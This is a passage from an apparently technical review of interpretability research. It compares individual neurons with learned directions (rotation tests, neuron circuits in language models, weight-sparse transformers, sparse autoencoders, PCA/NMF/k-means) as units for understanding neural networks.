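| 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |

Widening the layer 32-fold made neurons somewhat easier to describe, the opposite of the 2019 pattern, but the models were tiny and used a single random seed. Korznikov and colleagues also trained a model with 8,192 neurons per layer in which only the eight most active could respond at each point in the text. It scored 0.866, so limiting how many neurons respond at once helped about twice as much as the increase in width.

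This design resembles the MNIST comparison of 2019, which also widened only one kind of layer. But Korznikov and colleagues used real text to find out what excited each neuron, while Gilboa and Gur-Ari synthesised images. Both results could be right if widening a layer makes it harder to synthesise images that excite its neurons without making the neurons themselves less readable. Differences in the training setup could also explain the disagreement, especially if the wide networks in the 2019 study trained lazily.

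Part of the benefit of width may not depend on how the network assigns features to neurons. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* split each neuron into several and divided its connections among them, either according to the known features of a logical task or at random. Random splits worked nearly as well, which suggests that spreading the same connections over more neurons is enough to reduce collisions between features.

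None of these sweeps used human ratings of neurons. People have compared neurons across only two widths at a time, such as ResNet-50 and its wide version, which is too few to show a trend.

### Larger language models

Studies of full-sized language models cover a much greater range of sizes, but larger models usually have more layers as well as wider ones. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) compared language models with up to 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to 5 billion. They looked for Rosetta neurons, which respond to the same inputs in independently trained models. Two neurons match if each is the other's closest counterpart when both models process the same data.

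The number of matches grew more slowly than the total number of neurons, roughly as the total raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. The language models ranged from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons. Over that 50-fold range, the formula gives 7 to 15 times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share of all neurons falls to 14% to 31% of its starting value. Untrained networks produced few matches and no trend, so the matching procedure alone does not explain the result.

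Rosetta neurons also became more selective as models grew, responding to narrower and more coherent sets of inputs. The other neurons remained less selective and made up a growing share of the total. Dravid and colleagues explain this as competition between features for neurons. The most important features mostly have their own neurons and therefore reappear in different models. Less important features share neurons, in combinations that vary from one model to another. A large model can therefore have more interpretable neurons than a small one, even though they make up a smaller fraction of its neurons.

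This may reconcile two results that seem to conflict. *Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) took 1,000 random neurons from language models of each size and found the feature that each neuron responded to most. In larger models, a neuron's responses to that feature stood out less from its responses to everything else. Random samples should show this if most neurons belong to the less selective group.

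*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) used sparse probing, which tests whether a classifier can detect a known property of the text, such as being written in a particular programming language, from only a few neurons. According to the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), the 2023 paper found that larger models represent such properties more sparsely and specifically on average, splitting general concepts into more detailed ones. Because sparse probing looks for the best neurons for each property, its results can improve even while the average neuron becomes less interpretable.

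Another survey, *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), describes a similar disagreement about how neurons that respond to a single feature relate to a model's abilities. One group reduced the number of such neurons and found that performance improved, while another found that they became more common as a model's capacity grew.

The Pythia family of language models would allow a cleaner test. *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) used two Pythia models, both with 32 layers but with widths of 2,560 and 4,096, to separate the effects of width and depth on training gradients. Asking people to interpret randomly chosen neurons from both models would test how width affects interpretability at a fixed depth, although the widths differ by less than a factor of two.

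## The case for neurons as the unit

Comparing networks of different widths shows how readable their neurons are, but not whether a neuron is more readable than any other direction in the same layer. If it isn't, there is little reason to study neurons one at a time. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reached that conclusion in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*.

### Random directions that look meaningful

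Szegedy and colleagues took images that the network had not seen in training and found those that most strongly activated single neurons. They did the same for random directions and compared the resulting rows of images. All the images are real, so the comparison avoids the problems of synthesised images.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* compares the images that most strongly activate single neurons with those that most strongly activate random directions, in a convolutional network for MNIST and in AlexNet. In both networks, the images for a given neuron or random direction have visible properties in common. On MNIST, the paper describes one neuron as sensitive to a "lower round stroke" and one random direction as sensitive to a "lower left loop". It concludes that the meaning lies in the layer's space as a whole. It also points to word vectors, which are lists of numbers that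 represent words. Directions among word vectors capture relations between words, but rotating the whole space loses nothing, so a single coordinate is unlikely to mean much.

The test was weak because the researchers judged a few rows of images by eye. They gave no score and no count of rows that looked meaningless, and an MNIST row showed only about ten of the 10,000 test images. The descriptions were also loose. The researchers labelled one neuron as sensitive to an "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke", but nearly all its images were 2s, and so were the images for the direction with the lower left loop, so "the digit 2" would describe both.

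For almost any direction, the ten images with the highest responses would look similar, because the later layers of a classifier already group images by class. Suppose that along some random direction the 2s have an average response of 6, the next-highest digit averages 4, and both have a standard deviation of 1. With about 1,000 test images of each digit, the ten highest 2s score above about 8.3. An image of the other digit would have to be 4.3 standard deviations above that digit's average to reach the top ten, and the chance that any of the 1,000 does so is below 1%. The top ten would all be 2s, even if the network made no use of that direction.

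### Rotating a layer

*Network Dissection* replaced the visual judgement with a score. For each neuron, it found the activation level that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across a large set of images, and marked the regions above that level. It then compared these regions with the areas labelled in the dataset as each of 1,197 concepts. The score for a neuron and a concept, called intersection over union, is the area that both cover divided by the area that at least one covers. If a neuron's regions cover 5,000 pixels, lamps cover 6,000, and the overlap is 600, the score is 600/(5,000 + 6,000 − 600), or about 0.06. Any score above 0.04 counted as a match, so this neuron would be a lamp detector.

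A neuron's regions are small by construction, which limits the score. If a concept covers 5% of the total area and the neuron's regions cover 0.5%, the score cannot exceed 0.1. The threshold is therefore less lenient than it looks in the example, where 88% of the neuron's region lies outside the lamps. The researchers also asked people to check the labels. Among the neurons in AlexNet's last convolutional layer that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels that other people had written.

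The rotation test used the 256 neurons of that layer, in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes such as kitchens. The researchers multiplied each activation vector h by a random rotation matrix Q, which preserves lengths and angles. Each coordinate of Qh is the response along a random direction in the original layer, so they could score the 256 new coordinates exactly as they had scored the neurons. The rotation loses no information, because multiplying by Qᵀ recovers h, the input to the rest of the network, g: g(QᵀQh) = g(h).

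The rotated coordinates matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the neurons did. If concepts had no special relation to the neuron axes, the two numbers should have been about the same. When the researchers rotated the layer only part of the way towards Q, the number of distinct concepts fell by less.

The longer version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, checks that a network can learn to use a rotated layer without anyone undoing the rotation. With the early layers frozen and the later ones retrained from scratch, accuracy was 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with rotated ones, compared with 50.3% before retraining. The paper also repeats the full rotation ten times on an AlexNet trained on scenes and another trained on ImageNet, and the number of matched concepts dropped in both. The second network matters because Szegedy and colleagues had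 also used an AlexNet trained on ImageNet.

Visual checks can mislead. The images that most strongly activated the best rotated direction for heads looked highly consistent, but over the whole dataset that direction overlapped with heads less than the best single neuron did.

However, concepts do not automatically align with neurons. An AlexNet with batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations during training, was slightly more accurate than the standard AlexNet (50.5% against 50.0%), but its neurons matched significantly fewer concepts. The researchers suspected that the rescaling makes it easier for a network to rotate its axes as it learns.

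The rotation test is good evidence that neurons are better units than random directions, a claim Szegedy and colleagues had denied. It does not compare neurons with directions chosen for their meaning, and it can detect only concepts on the list. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) raises two further objections. Even in ResNet, which had the most matches, only a small fraction of neurons scored above 0.04 for any concept, and only about a quarter of the concepts matched any neuron. The method does not show whether the network uses a lamp detector to recognise lamps, because nobody removed the neuron to see what changed.

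*Feature Visualization* took a middle position. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than neurons. They considered this broadly consistent with both earlier results. They were drawing on experience rather than measurement, and they hand-picked the random directions they displayed. They also showed that directions can be combined by adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron, which produced a black-and-white mosaic. But they wrote that they had almost no idea how to choose meaningful directions.

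### Why a neuron's axis can be special

A rotation preserves a layer's information, so neuron axes can be special only if some part of the network treats them differently from other directions. In most networks, the non-linear function does this. Suppose two neurons receive the weighted sums (2, −1). The ReLU turns these into (2, 0). Rotating the sums by 45 degrees first gives about (2.1, 0.7). Both numbers are now positive, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged, and rotating back gives (2, −1) rather than (2, 0). The ReLU's effect therefore depends on the choice of axes. A weighted sum does not, because a change in the weights can always cancel a rotation. Researchers call axes that the architecture singles out in this way a privileged basis.

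A privileged basis makes it useful for features to line up with neurons. If a feature has its own neuron, the ReLU can remove a weak or accidental trace of it without affecting other features. If two features both lie at 45 degrees to the axes, every neuron receives a mixture of them and the ReLU can't remove one alone. This advantage doesn't guarantee alignment, since InceptionV1 uses ReLUs and has a neuron that responds to both cats and cars.

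Transformers contain both kinds of axes. In simplified form, the block of neurons in each layer computes

$$h = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,r), \qquad m = W_{\text{out}}\,h,$$

where r is the vector that passes from layer to layer, σ is the non-linear function, h holds the neurons' activations and m is the block's output. The activations h have a privileged basis because σ acts on each of them separately. The outputs m do not, because they are weighted sums that later layers read through more weighted sums. In Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, h has 14,336 numbers and m has 4,096, so each output coordinate mixes the activations of thousands of neurons. Word vectors resemble m more than h, which makes them a poor guide to what neurons do.

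### Circuits made of neurons

The distinction between h and m matters for research on circuits, the small sets of components that carry out a particular task in a network. Researchers who traced circuits with SAE features had usually compared those features with the block's outputs m. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that this had made neurons look worse than they are, and repeated the comparison with the activations h.

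Their main task was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". Each sentence x has a counterpart x′ with the subject switched between singular and plural. The measure m(x) is the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the other form. (Here m is a single number, not the block's output vector.) They used four types of sentence, each with 300 pairs for finding the circuit and 40 others for testing it.

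To choose the neurons, Arora and colleagues estimated how much the measure would change if a single neuron's activation moved from its value on x′ to its value on x. The standard method, integrated gradients, multiplies the size of that move by the average slope along the way:

$$\text{score}(v) \approx \big(v(x)-v(x')\big)\cdot\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\bigg|_{v^{(i)}},$$

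where v(x) is the activation on sentence x and v⁽¹⁾ to v⁽¹⁰⁾ are ten evenly spaced values between the two activations. If the activation rises from 1 to 3 and the average slope is 0.4, the neuron scores 0.8. They averaged the scores over the training pairs and kept the k neurons with the highest scores.

The result is only a candidate circuit, so they tested it by ablation, which means switching components off. On the held-out sentences, they replaced the activation of every neuron outside the circuit with its average over a dataset and let the rest of the model run as usual. Faithfulness is the share of the model's preference that survives:

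$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where m(∅) is the measure after replacing every neuron. If the full model's measure is 4, the circuit's is 3.8 and m(∅) is 0.2, faithfulness is 3.6/3.8, or about 95%. They also did the reverse, replacing only the circuit's neurons. If the circuit contains everything relevant, the preference should then disappear. They called the share that remains completeness, so the ideal value is 0.

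Circuits of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of the block's outputs with similar scores. With integrated gradients, they still needed somewhat more components than circuits of SAE features. Arora and colleagues closed that gap with RelP, a different way of scoring neurons. RelP freezes the non-linear parts of the model at their values for the given sentence, which leaves something close to a chain of weighted sums. One gradient calculation then replaces ten. They used the frozen model only to choose neurons and ran the ablations on the original. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness, comparable to SAE features. Because SAEs reproduce activations imperfectly, the comparison let SAE circuits include the leftover error as an extra component.

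The count of 200 treats the same neuron at two different words as two components. Even so, it is far smaller than the roughly 459,000 neurons that the model's 32 layers compute for every word or word fragment.

Arora and colleagues hypothesised that the non-linear function encourages features to line up with neurons, which would explain the gap between h and m. But h and m differ in size and position as well as in whether they have a privileged basis. A more direct test would be to rotate the activations at random, as *Network Dissection* did for AlexNet, and trace the circuits again.

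The result also held outside Llama. In Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model from Google, neuron circuits were again about 100 times smaller than output circuits and came close to circuits of SAE features. Gemma 2 9B showed a similar pattern, and SAEs with more features did not give noticeably smaller circuits. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes other work that found sparse computation by neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer and larger model. In that work, short descriptions of neurons could predict when the neurons responded strongly. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) studies transcoders, which imitate a block of neurons using a larger set of rarely active features. According to its subtitle, many of those features are "neurons in disguise".

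Arora and colleagues also traced a task with an intermediate step. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model can first work out that the state is Texas. Their method found 257 neurons with high scores for this question. They picked out 23 whose descriptions, written by a language model in an earlier project, were especially meaningful, and sorted them into six groups, such as "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital". They then multiplied each group's activations by a constant, which changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states.

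A single neuron in the "say a capital" group had a large effect across all 50 questions, and changing its activation could make the model answer with the state instead of the capital in most of them. This answers the objection that matching a neuron to a concept does not show that the network uses it. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand, which leaves more than 90% of the circuit out of the explanation.

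### Small circuits and mixed neurons

A small circuit shows that few neurons matter for a task, but not that each of them has a single meaning, because the test covers only the task's sentences. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars would look like a pure cat detector in an experiment without cars, where it would have a high score and pass the ablation test.

The agreement circuit contains such neurons. Activations in Llama can be negative as well as positive, so a neuron can respond to different things with each sign. One important neuron in layer 19 has negative activations for plural subjects in English, but its positive activations are less consistent and seem to include Spanish and Portuguese verb forms meaning "to be able to". For another, in layer 31, the automatic descriptions list words such as "There" and "Here" for one sign and the letter G in connection with train stations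 for the other. Other neurons are more coherent, such as one in layer 17 that has positive activations for plural nouns in several languages.

The size of the circuit also suggests that the model spreads some information across neurons. The model needs several steps to detect whether a subject is singular or plural, carry that information to another word and produce the right verb form, but 200 neurons is still a lot for one yes-or-no property. Many of them may hold partial copies of it, as in the wide image classifiers that Doimo and colleagues studied. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and call for better ways of grouping them.

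The averages used in the ablation may also make circuits look smaller. If they come from the task's own sentences, the replaced neurons still supply whatever those sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next. The circuit then has to supply only what differs between sentences. Using averages over ordinary text would be a harder test.

### Networks trained to have simpler neurons

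In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make neurons easier to understand by changing how models are trained. They trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually lowering the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also kept only the strongest quarter of the activations at each point in the network.

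Constraining most weights to be zero makes every set of axes in the network privileged, including the coordinates of the vector that passes between layers. Rotating a matrix that is mostly zeros generally fills it with non-zero numbers, so storing a concept along an arbitrary direction would use many of the network's few connections. Giving the concept its own neuron or coordinate uses fewer.

Gao and colleagues measured interpretability with 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that performed it at a fixed level of accuracy. They held everything outside the circuit at its average over the training data, which is a harder test than using averages over the task's own examples. When sparse and ordinary, dense models predicted code equally well overall, the circuits in the sparse models were about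 16 times smaller.

Small circuits do not guarantee clear neurons, so the researchers also examined three circuits by hand, choosing ones that seemed simple and spending about a day on each. In the quotation-mark circuit, one neuron responds to either kind of opening quote. Another activates positively for a double quote and negatively for a single quote. A later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and the second to copy its type to the end of the string. The two neurons and the parts of the later layer that take input from them have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses nine of them.

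Another circuit determines whether to close one list or two nested lists by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model fail, and it did. Very long lists also made dense models of similar ability fail, so the explanation predicted behaviour outside the models it came from.

Some components of the quotation-mark circuit in the sparse models had exactly one meaning across the full training data, but others did not. In harder tasks, concepts were often still spread across several components that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that sharing a few components may be efficient, or that their models were still too narrow, with thousands of coordinates compared with the millions of features in typical SAEs.

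How much capability is lost depends on what the researchers hold fixed. With the total size of the model fixed, setting more weights to zero gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. With the number of non-zero weights fixed, a larger model gave both smaller circuits and better predictions. Gao and colleagues enlarged the models by widening them without adding layers. Doubling the number of neurons while keeping the same number of non-zero weights gives each neuron half as many connections on average, and gives training many more possible connections to choose from. This result agrees with *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* and is the opposite of what Gilboa and Gur-Ari saw when they widened dense networks.

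The improvement with size has a limit so far, as Gao and colleagues could not go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, because modern chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. The researchers think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) adds that large parts of even these small models remain unexplained.

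Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, measured how much of a sparse model a person could understand one weight at a time. They set each weight to zero in turn and recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, for instance near verbs of speech such as "called" and "shouted". A rule passed only if restoring the weight just where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the weight's effect, and restoring it everywhere else recovered no more than 25%. The rule also had to work on text that wasn't used to write it.

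In the model from Gao and colleagues, 15% of the non-zero weights had such a rule. In a fairer comparison between two models with the same architecture, both trained on simple stories, the rate was 9.6% in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. Sparse training made individual weights much easier to explain, but most still had no short description that held up.

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two side by side, with linear maps that translate the activations of one into those of the other. In the sparse model, they changed a single coordinate that represents the type of quotation mark, then used a map to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. The map turns one coordinate of the sparse model into a combination of many coordinates in the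 dense one, so the dense model appears to store the type of quote along a direction.

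## The case for directions as the unit

Researchers who prefer directions think that most networks store features as combinations of neurons, as the dense model in the last experiment seems to store the type of quotation mark. On their view, a neuron matches a feature only when most of the combination's weight happens to fall on that neuron. They also think that people can find the right combinations from the activations alone, without knowing in advance what the features are.

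### Why features might be combinations

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, start from the observation that activation vectors are often additive. They gave a vision transformer a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball and a picture of both. The sum of the first two activation vectors was close to the third. Photographs of a dog, a cat and the two animals together gave the same result. Across ten such examples, the match was significantly better than a baseline, while adding the images' pixels gave no significant match.

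If activation vectors add up, each concept has its own direction. Subtracting the vector for "ball" from the vector for "pink ball" leaves something close to "pink", and adding that to "elephant" comes close to the vector for a pink elephant. This evidence comes from only ten examples, though, and plain addition also loses information. A blue triangle with a red square has the same sum as a blue square with a red triangle, because both combine blue, red, triangle and square. Klindt and colleagues list this as an open problem.

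The case for directions also relies on a theorem by Reizinger and colleagues. It assumes that a small set of underlying variables, such as which objects are present, generates the images in a particular way. If a classifier trained on those images reaches the best possible solution, its activations are a linear function of the variables, so each variable adds its own direction to the activation vector. The theorem does not imply that these directions line up with neurons. However, it assumes as many variables as neurons, and the case for directions matters most when variables outnumber neurons.

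For that case, Klindt and colleagues turn to compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a long list of mostly zeros from a short list of weighted sums. If at most K of N possible features are active at once, a layer can hold them in recoverable form when its width n exceeds roughly

$$K\log\frac{N}{K}.$$

With 100,000 possible features and 20 active at a time, about 170 neurons are enough to represent them, ignoring a constant factor. Recovering the features from so few neurons requires searching for the sparsest combination that fits their activations, which a classifier that reads features through fixed weighted sums cannot do.

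Much of the older evidence comes from word vectors. In one common test, people try to spot the intruder in a list of words that otherwise all score highly on one coordinate. According to Klindt and colleagues, accuracy rose from 57% to 71% in one study and from 46% to 92% in another after the researchers rewrote the vectors as sparse combinations of new directions. Word vectors have no privileged basis, so these results show that the methods work but are weaker evidence about layers of neurons.

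### Principal components, clusters and parts

To find a direction for a known concept, a researcher can collect examples and counterexamples and train a linear classifier to separate their activations. This requires a labelled set of images for every concept and cannot reveal a concept that nobody thought of. Other methods look for directions in the activations themselves. Their main assumption, according to *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (2024), is that an image network learns a few relevant concepts, each a linear combination of channels.

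Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that the common methods all solve versions of one problem:

$$\min_{U,\,V}\ \|A-UV^{\top}\|_F^2.$$

The matrix A holds the activations, with one row per image and one column per neuron. Each column of V is a direction, and each row of U gives the amount of each direction in one image. The expression is the total squared error in rebuilding A from U and V. The methods differ in the restrictions they place on U and V.

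Suppose a layer has two neurons, A and B. A photograph of something furry produces the activation vector (2, 2), a wheel produces (3, 0), and a furry toy on wheels produces their sum, (5, 2). The wheel direction lies along neuron A's axis, and the fur direction lies 45 degrees away from it. Neuron A responds to both fur and wheels, so it is polysemantic.

Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average activation vector and then picks the direction along which the images vary most. Each later direction must be at right angles to the earlier ones and cover as much of the remaining variation as possible. For the three photographs, the first direction lies about 17 degrees from neuron A's axis and the second at 107 degrees. Neither matches the fur or wheel direction, because those two are not at right angles to each other. Fel and colleagues also point out that PCA can miss a dog's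 head if every photograph in the set contains one, because the head then causes no variation.

K-means sorts the images into k groups with similar activations and uses each group's average, or centroid, as a direction. Each row of U then has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. With three groups, the furry toy on wheels gets its own direction, because k-means cannot describe it as fur plus wheels. With two groups, k-means puts the fur photograph and the wheel photograph together, since those two vectors are closest. But a centroid always lies among real activations, and it is also the closest equivalent to an activation atlas cell.

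Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative numbers in U or V, so directions can add up but never cancel. This tends to split images into parts. In the example, (2, 2) and (3, 0) rebuild all three photographs exactly. The two neuron axes do too, because any set of ReLU activations is already a sum of non-negative amounts of single neurons. NMF therefore must use directions other than the neuron axes only when it is limited to fewer directions than the layer has neurons.

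Fel and colleagues compared the three methods on activations from ten ImageNet classes. On the last layer of ResNet-50, PCA had the lowest relative error at 0.54, followed by NMF at 0.57 and k-means at 0.66. PCA set none of the amounts in U to zero, while NMF set 44% to zero and k-means 95%. An exact description that uses every component for every image is hard to read, and a very sparse one loses detail. Fel and colleagues considered NMF a good compromise.

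The best method also depends on the features. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, built a set of 28 edge filters that varied only in the spacing of the edges, their angle, and which side was dark. PCA missed the angle, and NMF found none of the three. Independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose responses are statistically independent, found all three. It also found every property they had predicted for the first two layers of InceptionV1, while PCA missed two in the first layer and one in the second. They judged the matches by eye.

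### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is limited to a few of its many directions for each activation vector. In the example, this limit favours the fur and wheels directions over the neuron axes, because rebuilding the activation vectors of the three photographs takes four non-zero amounts in total with fur and wheels and five with neurons A and B.

Training repeats four steps on a large collection of activation vectors:

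1. Encode. Compute the amount of each feature in the activation vector h as z = ReLU(Wh + b), where W and b are trainable weights.
2. Decode. Rebuild the activation vector as ĥ = Dz, where each column of D is a feature's direction, with length 1.
3. Score the result with the loss $\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\sum_j z_j$. The first term penalises a poor copy and the second penalises using many features.
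4. Adjust W, b and D to lower the loss.

In the example, the encoder can measure wheels with the weights (1, −1) and fur with (0, 1.41). The furry toy on wheels, (5, 2), then scores 3 for wheels and 2.83 for fur. The decoder adds 3 × (1, 0) and 2.83 × (0.71, 0.71), which gives back (5, 2). The weights that detect wheels differ from the direction that wheels add to the layer because the encoder has to subtract fur's contribution to neuron A. "The direction of a feature" can therefore mean either the encoder's weights or the direction the decoder adds, and images synthesised for the two may look different.

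The directions need a fixed length because the autoencoder could otherwise double every column of D and halve every amount, which lowers the penalty without changing the copy. The penalty also shrinks the amounts. If a single feature has strength 3, the loss (3 − z)² + λz is lowest at z = 3 − λ/2, so with λ = 1 the autoencoder gives 2.5. Many newer designs avoid this by capping the number of active features, which *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) includes as an option in its general definition.

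In step 1, an SAE computes the amounts with one weighted sum and a ReLU. Older sparse coding methods instead search for the best amounts separately for every activation vector, which is slow on large datasets. Klindt and colleagues cite a proof that the SAE's simple encoder cannot always recover features that a full search could, and report that more complex encoders recovered them better. A poor SAE result is therefore only weak evidence that a layer has no readable directions.

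Some properties may not fit a single direction. Klindt and colleagues give the pose of an object as an example, since turning the object far enough brings it back to where it began. Gilboa and Gur-Ari found shifted digits arranged in a ring, which has the same structure and needs at least two directions.

### An automated score for readability

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, devised an interpretability index to compare large numbers of neurons and directions. The index is the average similarity among the five real images that most excite a given neuron or direction. They measured similarity with LPIPS, which compares the activations that two images produce in another trained network. A direction scores well if its top five images all show red objects, and badly if they mix cats and car fronts.

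They checked LPIPS against the human answers that Zimmermann and colleagues had collected in the forced-choice task, using it to pick whichever of the two photographs was closer to the strongly exciting images. Its agreement with people reached 0.71 in the early layers of ResNet-50, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and was worse in later layers. They therefore ran most of their comparisons on an early block of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, with 256 neurons.

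K-means directions scored higher than the neurons, and higher than directions from PCA, independent component analysis and NMF. The result was about the same with 128, 256 or 512 directions. SAE features also scored higher than the neurons, but their best average index was −0.0188, compared with −0.0159 for k-means (arbitrary units, higher is better).

Klindt and colleagues then split the neurons at the median score and ran k-means on each half separately. The directions from the less readable 128 neurons scored about as well as those from the more readable 128. This is good evidence that an unreadable neuron can still carry part of a readable feature. The index also dropped sharply at points between two centroids, so not every direction in the layer was equally readable.

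However, the comparison is biased towards k-means. K-means groups images with similar activations, and the index is higher for a direction whose top images look alike. In an early layer, images that look alike tend to produce similar activations, so the method partly optimises what the index measures. The advantage of k-means was largest when Klindt and colleagues compared images by average colour and smaller when they compared them by label, which fits this explanation. In some analyses they also measured a response as closeness to a centroid or, for neurons, to a one-hot vector, which repeats the 2019 experiment's imbalance between atlas cells and single neurons.

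They also looked at pairs. For neurons a and b, they added the two activations after putting them on a common scale and computed

$$\text{synergy}(a,b)=II(a+b)-\max\big[II(a),\,II(b)\big],$$

where II is the index. If one neuron responds to cats and cars and another responds to cats and boats, their sum is highest for cats, and the synergy is positive. Most pairs had negative synergy, as one would expect from adding unrelated things, but a good fraction were clearer together than either neuron alone. Neurons that were already readable gained least. Some of the positive pairs are probably due to chance, because 256 neurons form 32,640 pairs and five images give a noisy score.

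The same analysis gave similar results for brains. One dataset covers responses to 1,379 images at 449 recording sites in the inferior temporal cortex of macaque monkeys, a region involved in recognising objects. K-means found directions for faces, keyboard keys, round objects and written characters, and these were more predictable than single sites. Another covers the responses of 159 neurons in a face area to 2,100 faces. The team that first analysed it had concluded that individual neurons encode separate, interpretable properties of faces. Klindt and colleagues found that combinations of neurons scored better than single neurons, both on their own measure and on standard measures of how cleanly a code separates such properties.

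They found the same pattern in brain scans of eight people, where directions also carried over between people and between sessions better than single units did. A unit in a scan is a small cube of tissue containing many neurons, so the scans give little evidence about single cells. The monkey recordings are more relevant, but the bias towards k-means applies to them too.

### Principal components in AlexNet

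Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, asked how much of a layer a person would have to study to understand most of it. In the first fully connected layer of AlexNet, 42 principal components accounted for 80% of the variance in activations. Reaching the same share took 2,782 of the layer's 4,096 neurons, even when those with the highest variance were chosen.

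PCA was bound to do best in this comparison, because no other k perpendicular directions capture more variance than the first k principal components. The size of the gap is still informative. If 4,096 neurons varied independently and by equal amounts, 42 components would account for about 1% of the variance. The real activations must therefore lie close to a low-dimensional subspace, with many neurons rising and falling together. This is expected if the layer spreads each signal over many neurons, as in the dilution explanation.

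High variance does not guarantee that the network uses a direction, so Dey and colleagues also removed components in order of variance and measured ImageNet accuracy. In most layers, removing the top principal components lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of top neurons. But the two removals delete very different amounts of variance. In the layer above, 42 components hold 80% of the variance, and 42 neurons hold far less. Ranking neurons by variance may also understate their importance, since Arora and colleagues found small circuits by ranking neurons by their effect on the output.

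In the user study, 22 people saw two versions of a row of images for each principal component or neuron. One version was ordered along the direction and the other was shuffled, and participants had to pick the one that changed smoothly from left to right. Principal components were more interpretable than neurons on average in every layer, and the differences were largest in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers.

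To make the rows, Dey and colleagues placed evenly spaced points along each direction and found the real image patches whose activations lay closest to each point. Moving along a single neuron's direction changes one activation and leaves thousands of others fixed, which hardly ever happens with real images, so the nearest patches may have little to do with the neuron. The main components follow the directions in which real activations vary most, so points along them have closer matches. The task also measures whether people can see a gradual change, so a neuron with a clear preferred image could fail it.

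The conference abstract *Learning dynamics reveal the natural basis of visual representation* reports another difference between neurons and directions. In ResNet-50 models, the components with the most variance were almost fully developed after one pass through the training data. Components with less variance took longer, and some changed until the final passes. Individual neurons showed no such order. The researchers defined the components from the finished network, so the order describes how training approaches its end result.

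### Asking people about neurons and directions

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024, revised March 2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues compared neurons and directions using 16,835 responses from 481 participants. One group judged neurons and another judged directions, both in the forced-choice task. An earlier comparison in a language model, by Bricken and colleagues, relied on one person who rated 162 neurons and features.

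The study tested 80 neurons from ResNet-50 and 80 from VGG16, an older classifier, and compared each with a matching direction. To find that direction, the researchers took the 300 images that activated the neuron most, used NMF to extract ten directions from the layer's activations on those images, and kept the one that was most often the strongest. They then ranked 2,900 images along it and chose the reference images from the two ends. If a neuron responds to cats and cars, NMF should separate the two patterns, and the chosen direction should represent the more common one.

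A direction could be readable without mattering to the network, so the study measured how sensitive the model's answer was to each neuron and direction by multiplying its activation by the slope of the output. The directions were about as important as the neurons in ResNet-50 and slightly more important in VGG16.

The first experiment showed that people could solve some trials by elimination, a flaw the same team later measured in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. For the other two experiments, the team picked weakly exciting images from the same categories as the strongly exciting ones. If no exact match existed, they used a broader category, such as dogs in general instead of a breed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

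| Network | Categories matched | Neurons | Directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | no | 78.8 | 83.5 |
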